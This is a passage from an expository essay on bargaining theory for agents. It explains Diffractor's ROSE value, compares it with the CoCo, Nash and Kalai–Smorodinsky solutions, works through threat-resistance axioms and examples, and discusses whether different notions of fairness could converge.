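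The commenter is right that a transparent agent can sincerely commit to harmful fallbacks. But this policy helps the agent only if the other side considers the threat when judging what is fair, and whoever designs the other side's notion of fairness must decide whether it should. The threat's sincerity is no reason to call the demand fair, though it is a reason to expect harm after a refusal.

The same commenter noted that players could also change what they want before bargaining starts, so that the equilibrium suits them better, but thought this a weak objection because the scheme doesn't make players report their preferences honestly anyway. As an alternative, the commenter suggested using what actually happens when talks fail as the fallback. But if talks always succeed, nobody can observe what that is, so one might have to assume that some negotiations fail and base the fallback on those.

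### When one player acts and the other can only pay

Diffractor later proposed a different solution, the Random-Order Surplus Extraction value, or ROSE value. It is easiest to follow in a game where Bob chooses what happens and Alice can do nothing except pay him. Bob can choose (0, 41) or (60, 30), where the first number in each pair is Alice's payoff and the second is Bob's.

Without a payment, Bob takes the option that gives him $41. The other option gives them $90 in total instead of $41, so Alice offers him $11.01 to choose it. Ignoring the extra cent, Bob gets $30 + $11 = $41 and Alice gets $60 − $11 = $49. In general, Bob gets the most he could have had without a payment, and Alice gets the rest of the largest possible total.

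Under the CoCo value, Bob's fallback is the option that puts him furthest ahead of Alice, which is (0, 41). Half his lead of 41 is 20.5, so Alice gets 45 − 20.5 = 24.5 and Bob gets 45 + 20.5 = 65.5.

If Bob also has a button that lowers Alice's payoff by 100 without affecting his own, he could press it while taking the 41 and end up 141 ahead of her. Under the CoCo value, Bob's payoff rises to 115.5 and Alice's drops to 45 − 70.5 = −25.5, which is worse for her than never having met him. The ROSE value is still (49, 41), because the button changes neither the largest total nor the most that Bob can get for himself.

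Bob might instead come to like pressing the button enough to value it at a dollar. He could then get 42 on his own. Under the ROSE value, he gets 42 and Alice gets 48, so his new taste leaves her a dollar worse off. Under the CoCo value or an equilibrium fallback, he gets 116 and she gets −26. The ROSE value still gives Bob an incentive to acquire harmful tastes, but it limits his gain to what the harm is worth to him.

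Under these terms, Bob gets none of the 49 that his cooperation adds. In another of the Kalais' examples, one player can give up $1 to benefit the other by $3. Under the CoCo value, the beneficiary pays $2 and each player ends up $1 better off. Under the ROSE value, the beneficiary pays just over $1 and keeps nearly all of the $2 combined gain.

Alice could be more generous by treating Bob's favourite option as the fallback and dividing the gain over it evenly. This also seems to ignore threats, since Bob can't name an option just because Alice fears it. But a tiny change in Bob's preferences can then change the split by a lot. Suppose he has a third option, (40, 40.9). He still prefers the option worth 41 to him, so the fallback is (0, 41) and Alice gets 24.5. If the third option becomes worth 41.1 to him, the fallback is (40, 41.1) and Alice gets 44.45. Making one of Bob's options 20 cents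 better has cost him about $20. Under the ROSE value, it would earn him 10 cents. Diffractor gives a practical reason to avoid such jumps. If the other side's preferences change slightly, a small payment should be enough to restore its old incentives.

### Why these terms follow from five axioms

In the game where Bob acts and Alice can only pay, the ROSE value is the only solution that meets these five conditions:

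- **Pareto optimality.** The payoffs add up to the largest possible total.
- **Maximin dominance.** Neither player gets less than it could guarantee by itself.
- **Redundancy invariance.** Adding a move that duplicates what Bob can already do changes nothing.
- **Threat resistance.** Giving Bob free buttons that destroy his own payoff or Alice's changes nothing.
- **Action monotonicity for Bob.** Bob never does worse by having more moves.

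The last condition is the one that let threats into the CoCo value, but here it applies only to Bob. In Chicken, an extra move can hurt a driver because the other driver can insist that it be used. Alice can only offer money, and Bob can turn it down.

The proof builds Bob's game up from a simpler one and then removes the scaffolding. With the numbers above, it runs as follows:

1. Start with a game in which Bob can choose (60, 30) or press a special button that produces (49, 41). Alice gets at least 49 whatever he does, and Bob can guarantee himself 41. These add up to 90, the largest total, so by maximin dominance and Pareto optimality the solution must be (49, 41).
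2. Give Bob the buttons that destroy payoffs. By threat resistance, the solution stays at (49, 41).
3. Give Bob back his original option of (0, 41). He could already produce this result by pressing the special button and destroying 49 of Alice's payoff. By redundancy invariance, the solution stays the same.
4. Take away the special button and the destructive ones, which leaves the original game. Bob has lost moves, so by action monotonicity he gets at most 41. He can still guarantee himself 41 by choosing (0, 41), so he gets exactly that. By Pareto optimality, Alice gets the other 49.

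The argument works for any list of options. In the first step, Bob keeps every option that gives Alice at least her ROSE payoff, and the third step restores the rest. None of the restored options can give Bob more than 41, because that is the most he can get for himself, so he can imitate each one by destroying something.

The second step relies mostly on threat resistance. Diffractor allows the buttons to have any finite strength and to differ between players, so the condition covers a player with a devastating weapon facing one with no weapon. But it covers only buttons that take away the same amount whatever the victim does. The ROSE value is less resistant to conditional threats, which hurt the victim only if it refuses to give in.

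The proof assumes its conclusion about threats, because threat resistance is one of its five conditions. Someone who thinks the more powerful side deserves a larger share can consistently reject that condition. But anyone who accepts all five must accept the single answer they imply.

### When both players can act

If both players have moves, it matters who commits first. Suppose player 1 commits to a strategy before player 2 chooses. Player 1 can then pay player 2 just enough to maximise their total payoff rather than its own. Player 1 keeps the rest, which is the largest total the two can reach given that strategy minus the most player 2 could get for itself. Player 1's extractable surplus, *S*₁, is the most it can keep this way with any strategy. *S*₂ is the same quantity for player 2 when player 2 commits first.

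The players may still be short of the largest total, *M*, because player 1 chose its strategy with only its own surplus in mind. Player 2 can therefore make a counterproposal. If player 1 helps to reach *M*, player 2 will make sure that it still gets *S*₁, plus a cent. Player 2 keeps the rest, so the payoffs are *S*₁ and *M* − *S*₁. If player 2 commits first, they are *M* − *S*₂ and *S*₂. Neither player has a better claim to go first, so the ROSE value is the average of the two orders:

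ROSE value for player 1 = ½*M* + ½(*S*₁ − *S*₂),

ROSE value for player 2 = ½*M* + ½(*S*₂ − *S*₁).

The formula has the same form as the CoCo value, except that the players compare how much surplus they could extract instead of how far ahead they could get in a fight. In the one-sided game, both orders give (49, 41).

Suppose the first hot-dog vendor commits first and goes to the beach. Vendor 2 would make $100 by following but only $80 at the airport, so vendor 1 pays it $20 to go to the airport and keeps $580. If vendor 2 commits first, it also goes to the beach. Vendor 1 would make $300 by following but only $240 at the airport, so vendor 2 pays it $60 to go to the airport and keeps $140 of its own $200. Vendor 1 then proposes the better arrangement, in which it has the beach to itself and vendor 2 still gets $140. That leaves vendor 1 with $540. Averaging the two orders gives $560 for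 vendor 1 and $120 for vendor 2.

A button that harms the other player at no loss to its owner doesn't help either player. If player 1 commits to making player 2 lose 100 whatever happens, the total and the most player 2 could get for itself both fall by 100, so the difference between them, which is what player 1 can extract, stays the same. The button also doesn't help player 1 when player 2 commits first. Player 2 has to compensate player 1 for giving up player 1's best result, and a button that gives player 1 nothing doesn't improve that result.

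The player who moves second must see the first mover's probabilities but not its actual move. Suppose Alice and Bob each call heads or tails. Alice wins 1 from Bob if the calls match and loses 1 if they don't, or she can pass and win 0.5. She can guarantee 0.5 by passing, and Bob can prevent her from averaging more by calling at random. If the second mover could see the actual call, Alice would get 0.5 when moving first and 1 when moving second, an average of 0.75, even though Bob need not concede more than 0.5. If the second mover sees only probabilities, Alice gets 0.5 in both orders. The acceptance-probability rule also depends on this distinction between probabilities and actual moves.

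The first mover must also assume that the other player simply chooses its best response. If player 2 could commit in advance to a way of responding, it could threaten to do the most harm it can unless player 1 gave in. Player 1 could then commit to a way of reacting to such threats, and so on without end. At each higher level, the winning plan is to threaten as much harm as possible. The ROSE value is defined using only the lowest level, where each player wants only the best result for itself. That restriction is a choice, and an opponent in a commitment race may not keep to it.

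The case for the ROSE value is also less complete with two active players. Diffractor has a version of the uniqueness proof for such games, but it needs axioms much less obvious than the five above.

### What each rule rewards

The table compares the rules. "Equilibrium fallback" means dividing the gain evenly over a correlated equilibrium.

| Game | CoCo value | Equilibrium fallback | ROSE value |
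|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 has a free button that costs player 2 $1,000 | (500, −500) | anything from (0, 0) to (500, −500) | (0, 0) |
| Bob chooses (0, 41) or (60, 30) | (24.5, 65.5) | (24.5, 65.5) | (49, 41) |
| The same, with a free button that costs Alice 100 | (−25.5, 115.5) | anything from (24.5, 65.5) to (−25.5, 115.5) | (49, 41) |
| Hot-dog vendors | (440, 240) | (440, 240) | (560, 120) |
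| Chicken, as above | (2, 2) | anything from (−1, 5) to (5, −1) | (2, 2) |

The vendors are an awkward case for the ROSE value, because neither is making a threat. Vendor 2 would actually go to the beach if talks failed. Going there costs vendor 1 $300 but earns vendor 2 only $20 more than the airport would. The CoCo value gives vendor 2 $140 more than it would get from open competition, while the ROSE value gives it only $20 more. The ROSE value therefore also reduces the reward for ordinary competition whenever competing hurts a rival much more than it helps the competitor.

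One can defend this because vendor 2's $240 under the CoCo value is more than it could earn at either location, even with the beach to itself, and most of it comes from its ability to hurt vendor 1's business. But a designer who thinks that cooperating partners should share their gains evenly will find $20 out of a joint gain of $280 insulting, so two designers who both reject threats could easily disagree about which split is fair.

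### The same answer from two selfish claims

The ROSE value can also be reached through the refusals that Yudkowsky recommends. Suppose that each player has a self-serving notion of fairness, according to which it is entitled to commit first. Player 1 thinks the fair outcome is *S*₁ for itself and *M* − *S*₁ for player 2, and refuses to let player 2 have more than that. Player 2 thinks the fair outcome is *S*₂ for itself and *M* − *S*₂ for player 1, and refuses to let player 1 have more. With penalties close to zero, they end up at the mutual-cap outcome,

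(*M* − *S*₂, *M* − *S*₁).

The payoffs there add up to 2*M* − *S*₁ − *S*₂, which leaves *S*₁ + *S*₂ − *M* unclaimed. If the players divide this evenly, player 1 gets

*M* − *S*₂ + ½(*S*₁ + *S*₂ − *M*) = ½*M* + ½(*S*₁ − *S*₂),

which is its ROSE value. In some games it is better to commit second. Each player then claims that position instead, and the result is the same.

Vendor 1 claims a split of (580, 100), and vendor 2 claims (540, 140). Vendor 1 limits vendor 2 to $100, and vendor 2 limits vendor 1 to $540. Together they get $640 of the possible $680, and dividing the remaining $40 evenly gives (560, 120).

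In this fallback, unlike the one behind the CoCo value, neither player tries to hurt the other for its own sake. Each claims as much as it can and refuses to reward the other's claim. The claims come from the game and not from anyone's opinion, so a designer can't improve an agent's position by giving it a greedier notion of fairness. The players still have to agree to divide the last part evenly, though. An agent that insisted on three-quarters of the final $40 would bring back the original problem on a smaller scale.

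The split also depends heavily on which moves the game contains. In the used-car example, if the seller can only keep the car or hand it over and the buyer can only pay, the seller is in Bob's position, and the price is just over the seller's minimum of $5,000. If both can instead commit to a single price and refuse every other, the seller claims the buyer's maximum of $8,000 and the buyer claims $5,000. If they refuse each other's claims, there is no sale, and dividing the $3,000 gain from a sale evenly gives the usual price of $6,500. The ability to refuse a profitable sale is a mild conditional threat. Under the ROSE value, it is worth $1,500 to the seller, even though such a refusal hurts both sides.

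## Where does the threat-resistant solution fall short?

The ROSE value's threat-resistance axiom covers only unconditional threats, so a conditional threat can still benefit whoever makes it. For example, a seller might threaten to refuse a profitable sale unless the buyer meets the seller's price.

### Threats that depend on the reply

Suppose player 2 can choose (2, 10) or (5, 3), and player 1 can only offer money. Player 2's favourite option also has the larger total, so the ROSE value is (2, 10) and nobody pays anything.

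Now suppose player 1 has a weapon that takes 100 from player 2, and can use it without losing anything. If the weapon takes the 100 whichever option player 2 chooses, the settlement stays the same, because an unconditional threat doesn't change what player 1 can extract.

Suppose instead that the weapon fires only if player 2 chooses player 2's favourite option, which turns (2, 10) into (2, −90). Once player 1 has committed to this, player 2's best reply is (5, 3). The total is then 8, of which player 2 could get 3, so player 1 can extract 5. Player 2 makes the usual counterproposal that player 1 put the weapon away while player 2 takes its favourite option and transfers the missing 3 to player 1, which gives (5, 7). If player 2 commits first, the weapon doesn't help and the result is still (2, 10). The average of the two orders is (3.5, 8.5), so player 1 gains 1.5 from having the weapon.

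| Player 1's weapon | CoCo value | ROSE value |
|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 10) | (2, 10) |
| Takes 100 whatever player 2 does | (52, −40) | (2, 10) |
| Takes 100 only if player 2 picks its favourite | (7, 5) | (3.5, 8.5) |

Player 1 would get no more than this from a weapon ten times as strong. Given player 1's commitment, its extractable surplus is the largest total the two can reach minus the most player 2 could get. Player 2 gets at most that maximum in the outcome with the largest total, so the surplus can't exceed player 1's payoff in that outcome. Player 1 can therefore never extract more than its best payoff without side payments, which is 5 here, and a weapon that only destroys things can't raise that payoff. Player 1 also keeps only half of the increase, because the order in which player 2 commits first counts equally.

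Player 1 still gains from the threat, though, and would give up as much as 1.5 to build the weapon. If both sides perfected such weapons, whichever committed first could extract its own best payoff. The settlement would then resemble a coin toss over who gets its way, with some of the waste recovered afterwards.

It isn't obvious that a bargaining rule should ignore all such acts. One reader of the proposal gave the example of a homeowner defending gold against a potential thief. The defense makes stealing much worse for the thief without changing the thief's other options. This has the same mathematical form as the weapon, but a rule that ignored it would treat the gold as if the thief already had it. The ROSE value takes the ability to defend the gold into account. If the other person could put the gold to better use, the homeowner hands it over and receives what they would have earned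 by keeping it. The same reader thought it reasonable to pay someone $10 to give up an action that would have earned them $10.

Payoffs alone don't distinguish defence from extortion, since both lower the other side's payoff from some of its replies. Telling them apart requires a view about what each side was entitled to do, and the definition of a threat already depends on such a view.

A stronger solution may exist. In comments on the proposal, Diffractor reported a candidate that seemed to avoid the problem, but then found that it was still open to conditional threats. Diffractor then described a different candidate that "provably evades" them but needed much more work. Diffractor doesn't appear to have published it, and the later posts, up to December 2024, are about updateless decision theory and infrafunctions, a generalisation of utility functions. The claim can't count for much yet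 because nobody else can check the proof or see which legitimate options the new rule would disregard along with the threats.

### One bargaining problem, three answers

The ROSE value adds up the players' payoffs, which requires side payments in a currency they value equally. The running example has no such currency, but we can invent one by weighting the payoffs. For a deal (*x*₁, *x*₂) on the frontier, we choose weights *a*₁ and *a*₂ so that no other deal has a larger weighted total *a*₁*x*₁ + *a*₂*x*₂. Their ratio is the rate at which the players can trade payoffs along the frontier at that point. On the edge from (0, 10) to (6, 8), player 2 gives up one unit for every three that player 1 gains, so the weights are 1 and 3. On the edge from (6, 8) to (10, 0), they are 2 and 1.

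Let *b*₁ be the most player 1 could ask for without leaving player 2 worse off than with no deal, and let *b*₂ be the same for player 2. If player 1 commits first, it can insist on *b*₁, so its extractable surplus in the invented currency is *a*₁*b*₁. Player 2's is *a*₂*b*₂. The ROSE value for player 1 is therefore

½(*a*₁*x*₁ + *a*₂*x*₂) + ½(*a*₁*b*₁ − *a*₂*b*₂).

The deal is a solution, or ROSE point, if this equals *a*₁*x*₁, which is what player 1 actually gets from it. Rearranging gives

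*a*₁(*b*₁ − *x*₁) = *a*₂(*b*₂ − *x*₂).

At a ROSE point, both players fall equally far short of the best they could ask for, measured in the invented currency. Nash's solution meets a similar condition,

*a*₁(*x*₁ − *d*₁) = *a*₂(*x*₂ − *d*₂),

where *d*₁ and *d*₂ are the disagreement payoffs, so there the two players' gains are equal. Neither condition depends on anyone's choice of units, because multiplying a player's payoffs by ten divides its weight by ten.

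In the running example, each player's best is 10, and three deals meet the ROSE condition.

| Deal | Weights | Player 1's weighted shortfall | Player 2's weighted shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 8.33) | 1 and 3 | 1 × 5 = 5 | 3 × 1.67 = 5 |
| (6, 8) | 1 and 2 | 1 × 4 = 4 | 2 × 2 = 4 |
| (7.5, 5) | 2 and 1 | 2 × 2.5 = 5 | 1 × 5 = 5 |

(At the corner, any weights between those of the two edges will do.)

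The ROSE condition can have several solutions, whereas Nash's has only one. As a deal shifts in player 1's favour, player 1's gain grows and player 2's shrinks. Player 2 also loses at least as much for each further unit player 1 gains as for the last, so player 1's weight never falls relative to player 2's. The left side of Nash's equation therefore keeps growing relative to the right, and the two sides are equal only once. In the ROSE condition, player 1's shortfall shrinks while player 1's weight grows. These changes have opposite effects on the left side of the equation, so the two sides can be equal several times. On a straight frontier the weights never change, so there is only one ROSE point.

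The choice between equal gains and equal shortfalls also arises in another debate in economics. In *A Perspective-Invariant Approach to Nash Bargaining*, Nalebuff (2019) describes negotiating with a company 2,000 times the size of his own over how to share a $5 million saving. The larger company asked for 80 per cent, arguing that money mattered less to it, so it needed more to be equally pleased. Nalebuff's side replied that if money mattered so little, the larger company could easily give up 80 per cent. Nalebuff measures each side's sacrifice as the ROSE condition does, from the best result that the other side would still accept. He finds no theoretical reason to prefer either perspective, and the experiments he cites don't settle the question. People came closer to equal sacrifices in one, while most came closer to equal gains in another.

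Applying Nash's reasoning to sacrifices also shows where the three answers come from. Nash's proof placed the deals inside a larger set with a straight frontier and an obviously fair midpoint. If we measure from the players' best payoffs, the running example fits inside three such sets, with frontiers from (0, 10) to (10, 6.67), from (2, 10) to (10, 6) and from (5, 10) to (10, 0). The midpoints of these frontiers are the three ROSE points, and the argument supports each equally well.

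One can accept this and let a rule return a set of deals, as Gul and Pesendorfer (2020) deliberately do in *Lindahl Equilibrium as a Collective Choice Rule*. They call a deal equitable if it evenly splits a fixed surplus in some simpler problem that is at least as favourable to everyone as the real one. Nash's solution and Kalai and Smorodinsky's both qualify when there are two players, and so do all three ROSE points here. A set describes well which deals people could reasonably defend, but a program that has to accept or refuse an offer needs a single fair point.

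The choice among the ROSE points also matters more than the choice between the older rules, because player 1's payoff differs by only two-thirds of a unit between Nash's rule and Kalai and Smorodinsky's, but by as much as 2.5 between ROSE points. If player 1 insists on (7.5, 5) and player 2 on (5, 8.33), the mutual-cap outcome is (5, 5). Diffractor calls the non-uniqueness a big issue. The CoCo value is also non-unique in some games without side payments, but it is always unique in a pure bargaining problem. The players could bargain again over which ROSE point to use, but they would need a shared procedure for that too.

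### Better than a coin toss

All the ROSE points are at least as good for both players as tossing a coin to decide who dictates the deal. In the running example, the toss is worth (5, 5), and each of the three ROSE points gives both players at least 5.

This holds in every two-player bargaining problem. Suppose player 1 would dictate (*b*₁, *y*₂), leaving player 2 with *y*₂. That deal can't have a larger weighted total than the ROSE point, so

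*a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₂*y*₂ ≤ *a*₁*x*₁ + *a*₂*x*₂.

It follows that *a*₂(*x*₂ − *y*₂) is at least *a*₁(*b*₁ − *x*₁), which by the ROSE condition equals *a*₂(*b*₂ − *x*₂). Dividing by *a*₂ and rearranging gives

*x*₂ ≥ ½(*b*₂ + *y*₂).

The right-hand side is what player 2 expects from the toss. The same argument with the players exchanged covers player 1.

Nash's solution doesn't always pass this test. In an example from Gul and Pesendorfer, Ann and Bob have a peanut butter cake and a chocolate cake to divide. Ann likes both equally, while Bob is allergic to peanuts. If all the cake a person can use is worth 1 to them, each cake is worth ½ to Ann and the chocolate cake is worth 1 to Bob. Nash's rule gives Ann the peanut butter cake and Bob the chocolate one, which is worth (½, 1) to them. If they tossed a coin instead, Ann would take both cakes when she won and would still get the peanut butter cake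 when Bob won, because he has no use for it. She would expect ¾ and Bob would expect ½. Nash's rule gives Ann less than that, and so does Kalai and Smorodinsky's, which gives her ⅔. The ROSE point is (¾, ½), where Ann gets the peanut butter cake and half of the chocolate.

Ann can defend this division by saying that the peanut butter cake was never in dispute, so they should share only the chocolate. Bob can answer that without his allergy they would have had one cake each, and that he shouldn't lose half of his because he is allergic. The coin toss favours Ann because Bob's allergy leaves her the peanut butter cake even when she loses. Someone who thinks fairness shouldn't depend on what the winner doesn't want has no reason to adopt the coin toss as a test of fairness.

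### When a worse breakdown changes nothing

The disagreement point affects the ROSE condition only by limiting what each side can ask for. Suppose that in the running example, disagreement now gives player 2 −20 instead of 0 and still gives player 1 0. Nash's rule then maximises *x*₁(*x*₂ + 20), which moves its solution from (6, 8) to (10, 0). The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution moves from (6.67, 6.67) to (8, 4). The ROSE points don't move, because player 1 could already ask for 10 before the change, and no deal on the frontier gives it more.

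A player can still gain by improving what it would get without a deal. If player 2 could get 4 without a deal, it would reject anything worse, and the most player 1 could ask for would fall from 10 to 8. The ROSE points would become (4, 8.67), (6, 8) and (6.5, 7), and two of the three would be better for player 2 than before. If player 2 then lost that alternative, player 1 could reasonably ask for more again. But once player 2 would accept even the worst deal on the frontier, player 1 gains nothing by making disagreement even worse for player 2. By this reasoning, two people who have settled on a fair deal shouldn't change it when they learn that sharks will eat one of them if talks fail.

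In economics, Diskin and Felsenthal (2007) make a similar proposal in *Individual rationality and bargaining*, replacing Nash's disagreement point with a new reference point. On their view, it isn't rational for a player to accept less than it would get from its worst Pareto-optimal agreement, or less than it could get by acting alone. In the example where disagreement costs player 2 20 units, this moves the reference point back to (0, 0). Maximising Nash's product from there gives (6, 8) again, a single answer that is also unaffected by the threat. A designer whose main worry is a terrible disagreement point therefore doesn't need the ROSE condition or its three solutions. The ROSE value is more useful in games where the players' moves also affect which deals are possible.

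### The bomb in the group house

With three or more players, bargaining rules usually rely on the Shapley value, which gives each player the value it adds when players join a group one at a time, averaged over all possible orders. One can find a group's worth by treating it as a single player facing everyone else and applying a two-player rule. The CoCo value extends to many players this way, and it seems the ROSE value should too.

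That fails in a small example. Four people share a house worth $10 to each of them, and the house contains a bomb that will destroy it unless someone pays the bomb a dollar. The bomb counts as a player that gets 0 if it explodes and −1 if it doesn't. If it explodes, the housemates get nothing. The bomb can secure 0 by exploding, so a workable settlement has to give it at least 0.

When some housemates form a group and the others are outside with the bomb, the outsiders have to pay the bomb a dollar to keep it from exploding. If the bomb joins the group, the group has to pay the dollar instead, so its value falls by $1. The bomb doesn't change the group's value if it joins first or last. With four housemates, the bomb has five possible positions in the joining order, three of them in the middle, so its average contribution is −$0.60. The housemates therefore pay it only 40 cents between them,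 and it explodes. The shortfall grows as housemates are added, because with *n* of them the bomb gets −(*n* − 1)/(*n* + 1), which approaches −1.

The repair puts individual players in a random order instead of pitting teams against each other. The calculation starts with the last player, who would do whatever is best for itself. The player before it offers just enough to change its mind and keeps the surplus. The next player up then compensates that player for joining a larger plan, and so on to the front. The calculation then runs from front to back. Each player in turn guarantees those ahead of it what they can already claim, proposes a plan that is better for the whole group so far, and keeps the rest. Averaging over all orders gives the Random-Order Surplus Extraction (ROSE) value, which is named after this procedure.

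With two housemates and the bomb, the house survives in every order. The bomb gets exactly 0, one housemate pays the whole dollar and keeps $9, and the other keeps $10. Each housemate pays in half of the orders, so each gets $9.50 on average.

The new procedure keeps most of the two-player version's properties. The payoffs still add up to the largest possible total, no player gets less than they could secure alone, and players still gain nothing by making unconditional threats. Identical players get identical payoffs, and adding a player who can't do anything and doesn't care about the result changes nothing for the others. But a group no longer has a fixed value, so two alliances can't use the two-player formula to settle a dispute between them and then each divide their share internally.

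### The baker who has already bought the flour

The many-player ROSE value never gives anyone more than the highest payoff they could get without side payments. This cap limits how much anyone can gain by making threats, but it also limits the payoffs of people who are useful to others.

Suppose Bob has spent $1 on ingredients and baked a loaf that is worth $5 to Alice. He can give it to her or throw it away, and he doesn't care which. His highest payoff from here on is 0, so Alice has to pay him only a cent. She gains almost $5 and he loses 99 cents. If Bob foresees this, he won't bake, and they miss out on a joint gain of $4. The CoCo value would give him $2.50 for the finished loaf, leaving him a profit of $1.50.

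The obvious reply is that Bob should call Alice before he starts baking. At that point baking costs him a dollar, so Alice has to promise him $1.01 to make it worthwhile. If there is only an even chance that she will want bread, she can promise to pay $2.02 if she does. The promise is harder to design when she might want the bread a lot or only a little. Her payments have to average $1.01 across the possible cases, but whichever case occurs, she would prefer to have promised less for that case and more for the others.

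Calling ahead solves the sunk-cost problem for people who can make binding promises, as transparent agents can. But it gives Bob almost none of the gain, since he ends up with one cent and Alice with $3.99. He earns about as little as a baker with many identical competitors would, even though he has none.

Bob does better if both sides can commit to a price and refuse all others, because the two-player formula then gives each side half of the loaf's value. But Bob doesn't want the bread himself, so his refusal to hand it over is a conditional threat, like the seller's refusal to part with the car. A rule that gave no weight to conditional threats would probably remove this protection and leave Bob with one cent again. Anyone who strengthens the ROSE value therefore has to explain why a baker may withhold a loaf but player 1 may not use its weapon.

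### Open problems in the mathematics

A ROSE point always exists in a two-player bargaining problem. Each player has no shortfall at their own favourite deal, so their weighted shortfalls must be equal somewhere between the two deals. There is no such proof for general games without side payments.

Diffractor proved that a broad class of rules always has a solution, but the ROSE value fails one of the theorem's conditions. The proof works by finding weights at which the invented currency leads back to the deal it started from. Converting a player's money back into its own payoff means dividing by its weight, which is a problem if the weight is zero. The theorem therefore requires that a player with zero weight still earn some of the currency, for example by doing small favours for others. Its converted payoff would then be infinite, so no solution can give a player zero weight. Under the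 ROSE value, others pay a player only enough to cover its own costs, which shrink to zero along with its weight. Most of the proof may still apply, but it lacks a step to replace this condition.

A more practical gap is private information. The Kalais extended the CoCo value to players with private information, but the ROSE value has no such extension, and it depends heavily on each side knowing what the other could get for itself. In the earlier example where Bob chooses between (0, 41) and (60, 30), he could falsely claim that the first option is worth 89 to him. Alice would still gain by paying him 59 to choose the second, and he would end up with 89 instead of 41.

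Computing the value is also difficult. Ten players can move in 3,628,800 different orders, and solving each order requires a chain of calculations in which every player anticipates all later players. Sampling orders would give a good estimate of the average, but finding an efficient way to solve even one order remains an open problem.

The ROSE value also doesn't follow from any account of how rational agents reason. It assumes that whoever commits second makes its best reply, and conditional threats work by exploiting that assumption. An agent that has never heard of the rule might still respond to the incentives it creates, but nobody has yet shown that such an agent would arrive at the rule by itself.

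## Can such rules become common ground?

Agents that refuse to reward each other's demands lose little when their notions of fairness nearly agree, but much more when they don't. So it matters whether agents would have a reason to arrive at similar notions when their designers never consulted each other.

### The case for convergence

Yudkowsky gives such a reason in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*. If every agent uses a descending schedule, an agent that adopts a more self-serving notion of fairness does worse against any counterpart whose schedule stays the same. Adopting a softer notion also leaves an agent worse off on average, because some counterparts will exploit it. Yudkowsky concludes that everyone has an incentive to follow the "Galactic Schelling Point". A Schelling point is an option that people choose without communicating,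 because it stands out and they expect others to choose it too.

The argument shows why agents would keep a notion of fairness that is already common, but not which notion should become common. Suppose two players divide $10, everyone considers an even split fair, and every agent applies a penalty of 0.1. A new agent in player 2's position that claims $7 ends up with $4.78 instead of $5. If everyone instead considers it fair for player 1 to get $7 and player 2 to get $3, a new agent in player 2's position that claims $5 ends up with $2.78 instead of $3. The agent loses 22 cents in both cases, so it has as much incentive to follow a lopsided convention as an even one. The loss depends only on how far its claim exceeds what its counterpart considers fair.

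Yudkowsky hoped that knowing how an agent should use a notion of fairness would help him work out what that notion should be. The example suggests that good incentives won't be enough to settle this, since both conventions have them. Some other feature has to make one notion stand out. Symmetry can do this, but most negotiations are asymmetric.

Designers might still agree on what to rule out. Stastny and colleagues give an example with two possible deals, (15, 10) and (1, 11). The second has a smaller total, is more unequal and gives the worse-off player less, so no impartial rule would prefer it. Agents that follow different impartial rules would therefore all consider a demand for (1, 11) unfair. This partial agreement is useful because agents refuse less often when they disagree less.

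### Choosing a notion is another bargaining problem

In the running example, Nash's rule picks (6, 8) and the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule picks (6.67, 6.67). Suppose each player's designer can choose either rule, and both agents apply a penalty of 0.1. If each agent's rule favours the other side, the agents toss a coin to choose between the two deals.

| | Player 2 uses Nash's rule | Player 2 uses Kalai and Smorodinsky's |
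|---|---|---|
| Player 1 uses Nash's rule | (6, 8) | (6.33, 7.33) |
| Player 1 uses Kalai and Smorodinsky's | (5.86, 6.59) | (6.67, 6.67) |

If both designers choose the same rule, neither gains by switching, so both matching pairs are equilibria. But player 1 is better off if they both use Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule, and player 2 is better off if they both use Nash's. The designers want to choose the same rule but disagree about which one, and a notion of fairness was supposed to solve this problem.

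A player also loses little by holding out. If player 2 uses Nash's rule, player 1 loses only 0.14 by refusing to adopt it. Player 1's designer should therefore choose Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule if there is more than a 30 per cent chance that player 2 will use it. Player 2's designer should choose Nash's rule if there is more than an 11 per cent chance that player 1 will use it. If each designer thinks the other is equally likely to choose either rule, both hold out, and their agents get (5.86, 6.59). Raising the penalty to 0.5 raises the two thresholds to 77 and 57 per cent, so both designers would give way at even odds. But if they held out, their agents would get only (4.89, 5.78).

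Designers have more in common if they don't know which position their agents will occupy. An agent that is equally likely to be player 1 or player 2, and measures its payoffs on the same scale in both positions, expects 7 if everyone uses Nash's rule and 6.67 if everyone uses the other rule. In this example, every such designer would prefer Nash's rule. A company that builds agents only for sellers has no such reason to compromise.

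### Bargaining again from a better fallback

The ROSE condition has three solutions in the running example, (5, 8.33), (6, 8) and (7.5, 5), so two players who both accept it can still disagree about which to use. Diffractor suggests treating this disagreement as a new bargaining problem and applying the condition again. The fallback in the new problem, here (5, 5), gives each player its payoff from the solution it likes least.

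Player 1 can now ask for at most 7.5 and player 2 for at most 8.33. At (6.67, 6.67), where the weights are 2 and 1, player 1 gets 0.83 less than its maximum and player 2 gets 1.67 less, so their weighted shortfalls are equal. No other deal between the extremes makes them equal, so the second round ends with this deal.

In other problems, the second round may also produce several solutions, and the players would then need a third round. With two players and a fixed frontier, the range in dispute shrinks every round, because every ROSE point is at least as good for both players as tossing a coin over who dictates the deal. In the example, the second round's coin toss is between (7.5, 5) and (5, 8.33), so player 1 can't get less than 6.25 or player 2 less than 6.67. In every round, each player's worst result rises at least halfway towards their best. After ten rounds, less than a thousandth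 of the original range is left, so the players could stop and accept the latest fallback.

Diffractor had not proved that the process converges in general. With more than two players, it is unclear whether ROSE points are still always better than the coin toss, or how an agent should limit the payoffs of several opponents at once. According to Diffractor, Harsanyi had a similar idea for choosing among several solutions, but thought that a large group of players might stay with one solution because finding a better one nearby would be too hard.

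The players must also accept each new fallback. A reader objected that one obstinate player could still threaten to destroy everything over the last small slice. Diffractor replied that nobody can prevent an opponent from being obstinate, but an agent can make sure the opponent doesn't gain by it. Doing so relies on the methods for resisting unfair demands, which brings back some of their losses.

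Starting from the least-liked ROSE points stops the players from influencing the fallback. Suppose players with different rules instead bargain again from their mutual-cap outcome. With Nash's rule and Kalai and Smorodinsky's, the fallback is (6, 6.67), and the frontier between the two fair points is straight. Both rules then pick its midpoint, (6.33, 7.33), so the players agree. But if player 1 had claimed that (7.5, 5) was fair, the fallback would have been (6, 5) and the midpoint (6.75, 6.5), so player 1 would have gained 0.42 by exaggerating. The mutual-cap outcome discourages exaggeration only if the players leave the remaining gains unclaimed or divide them in a way that their claims can't affect.

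### A contest between rules

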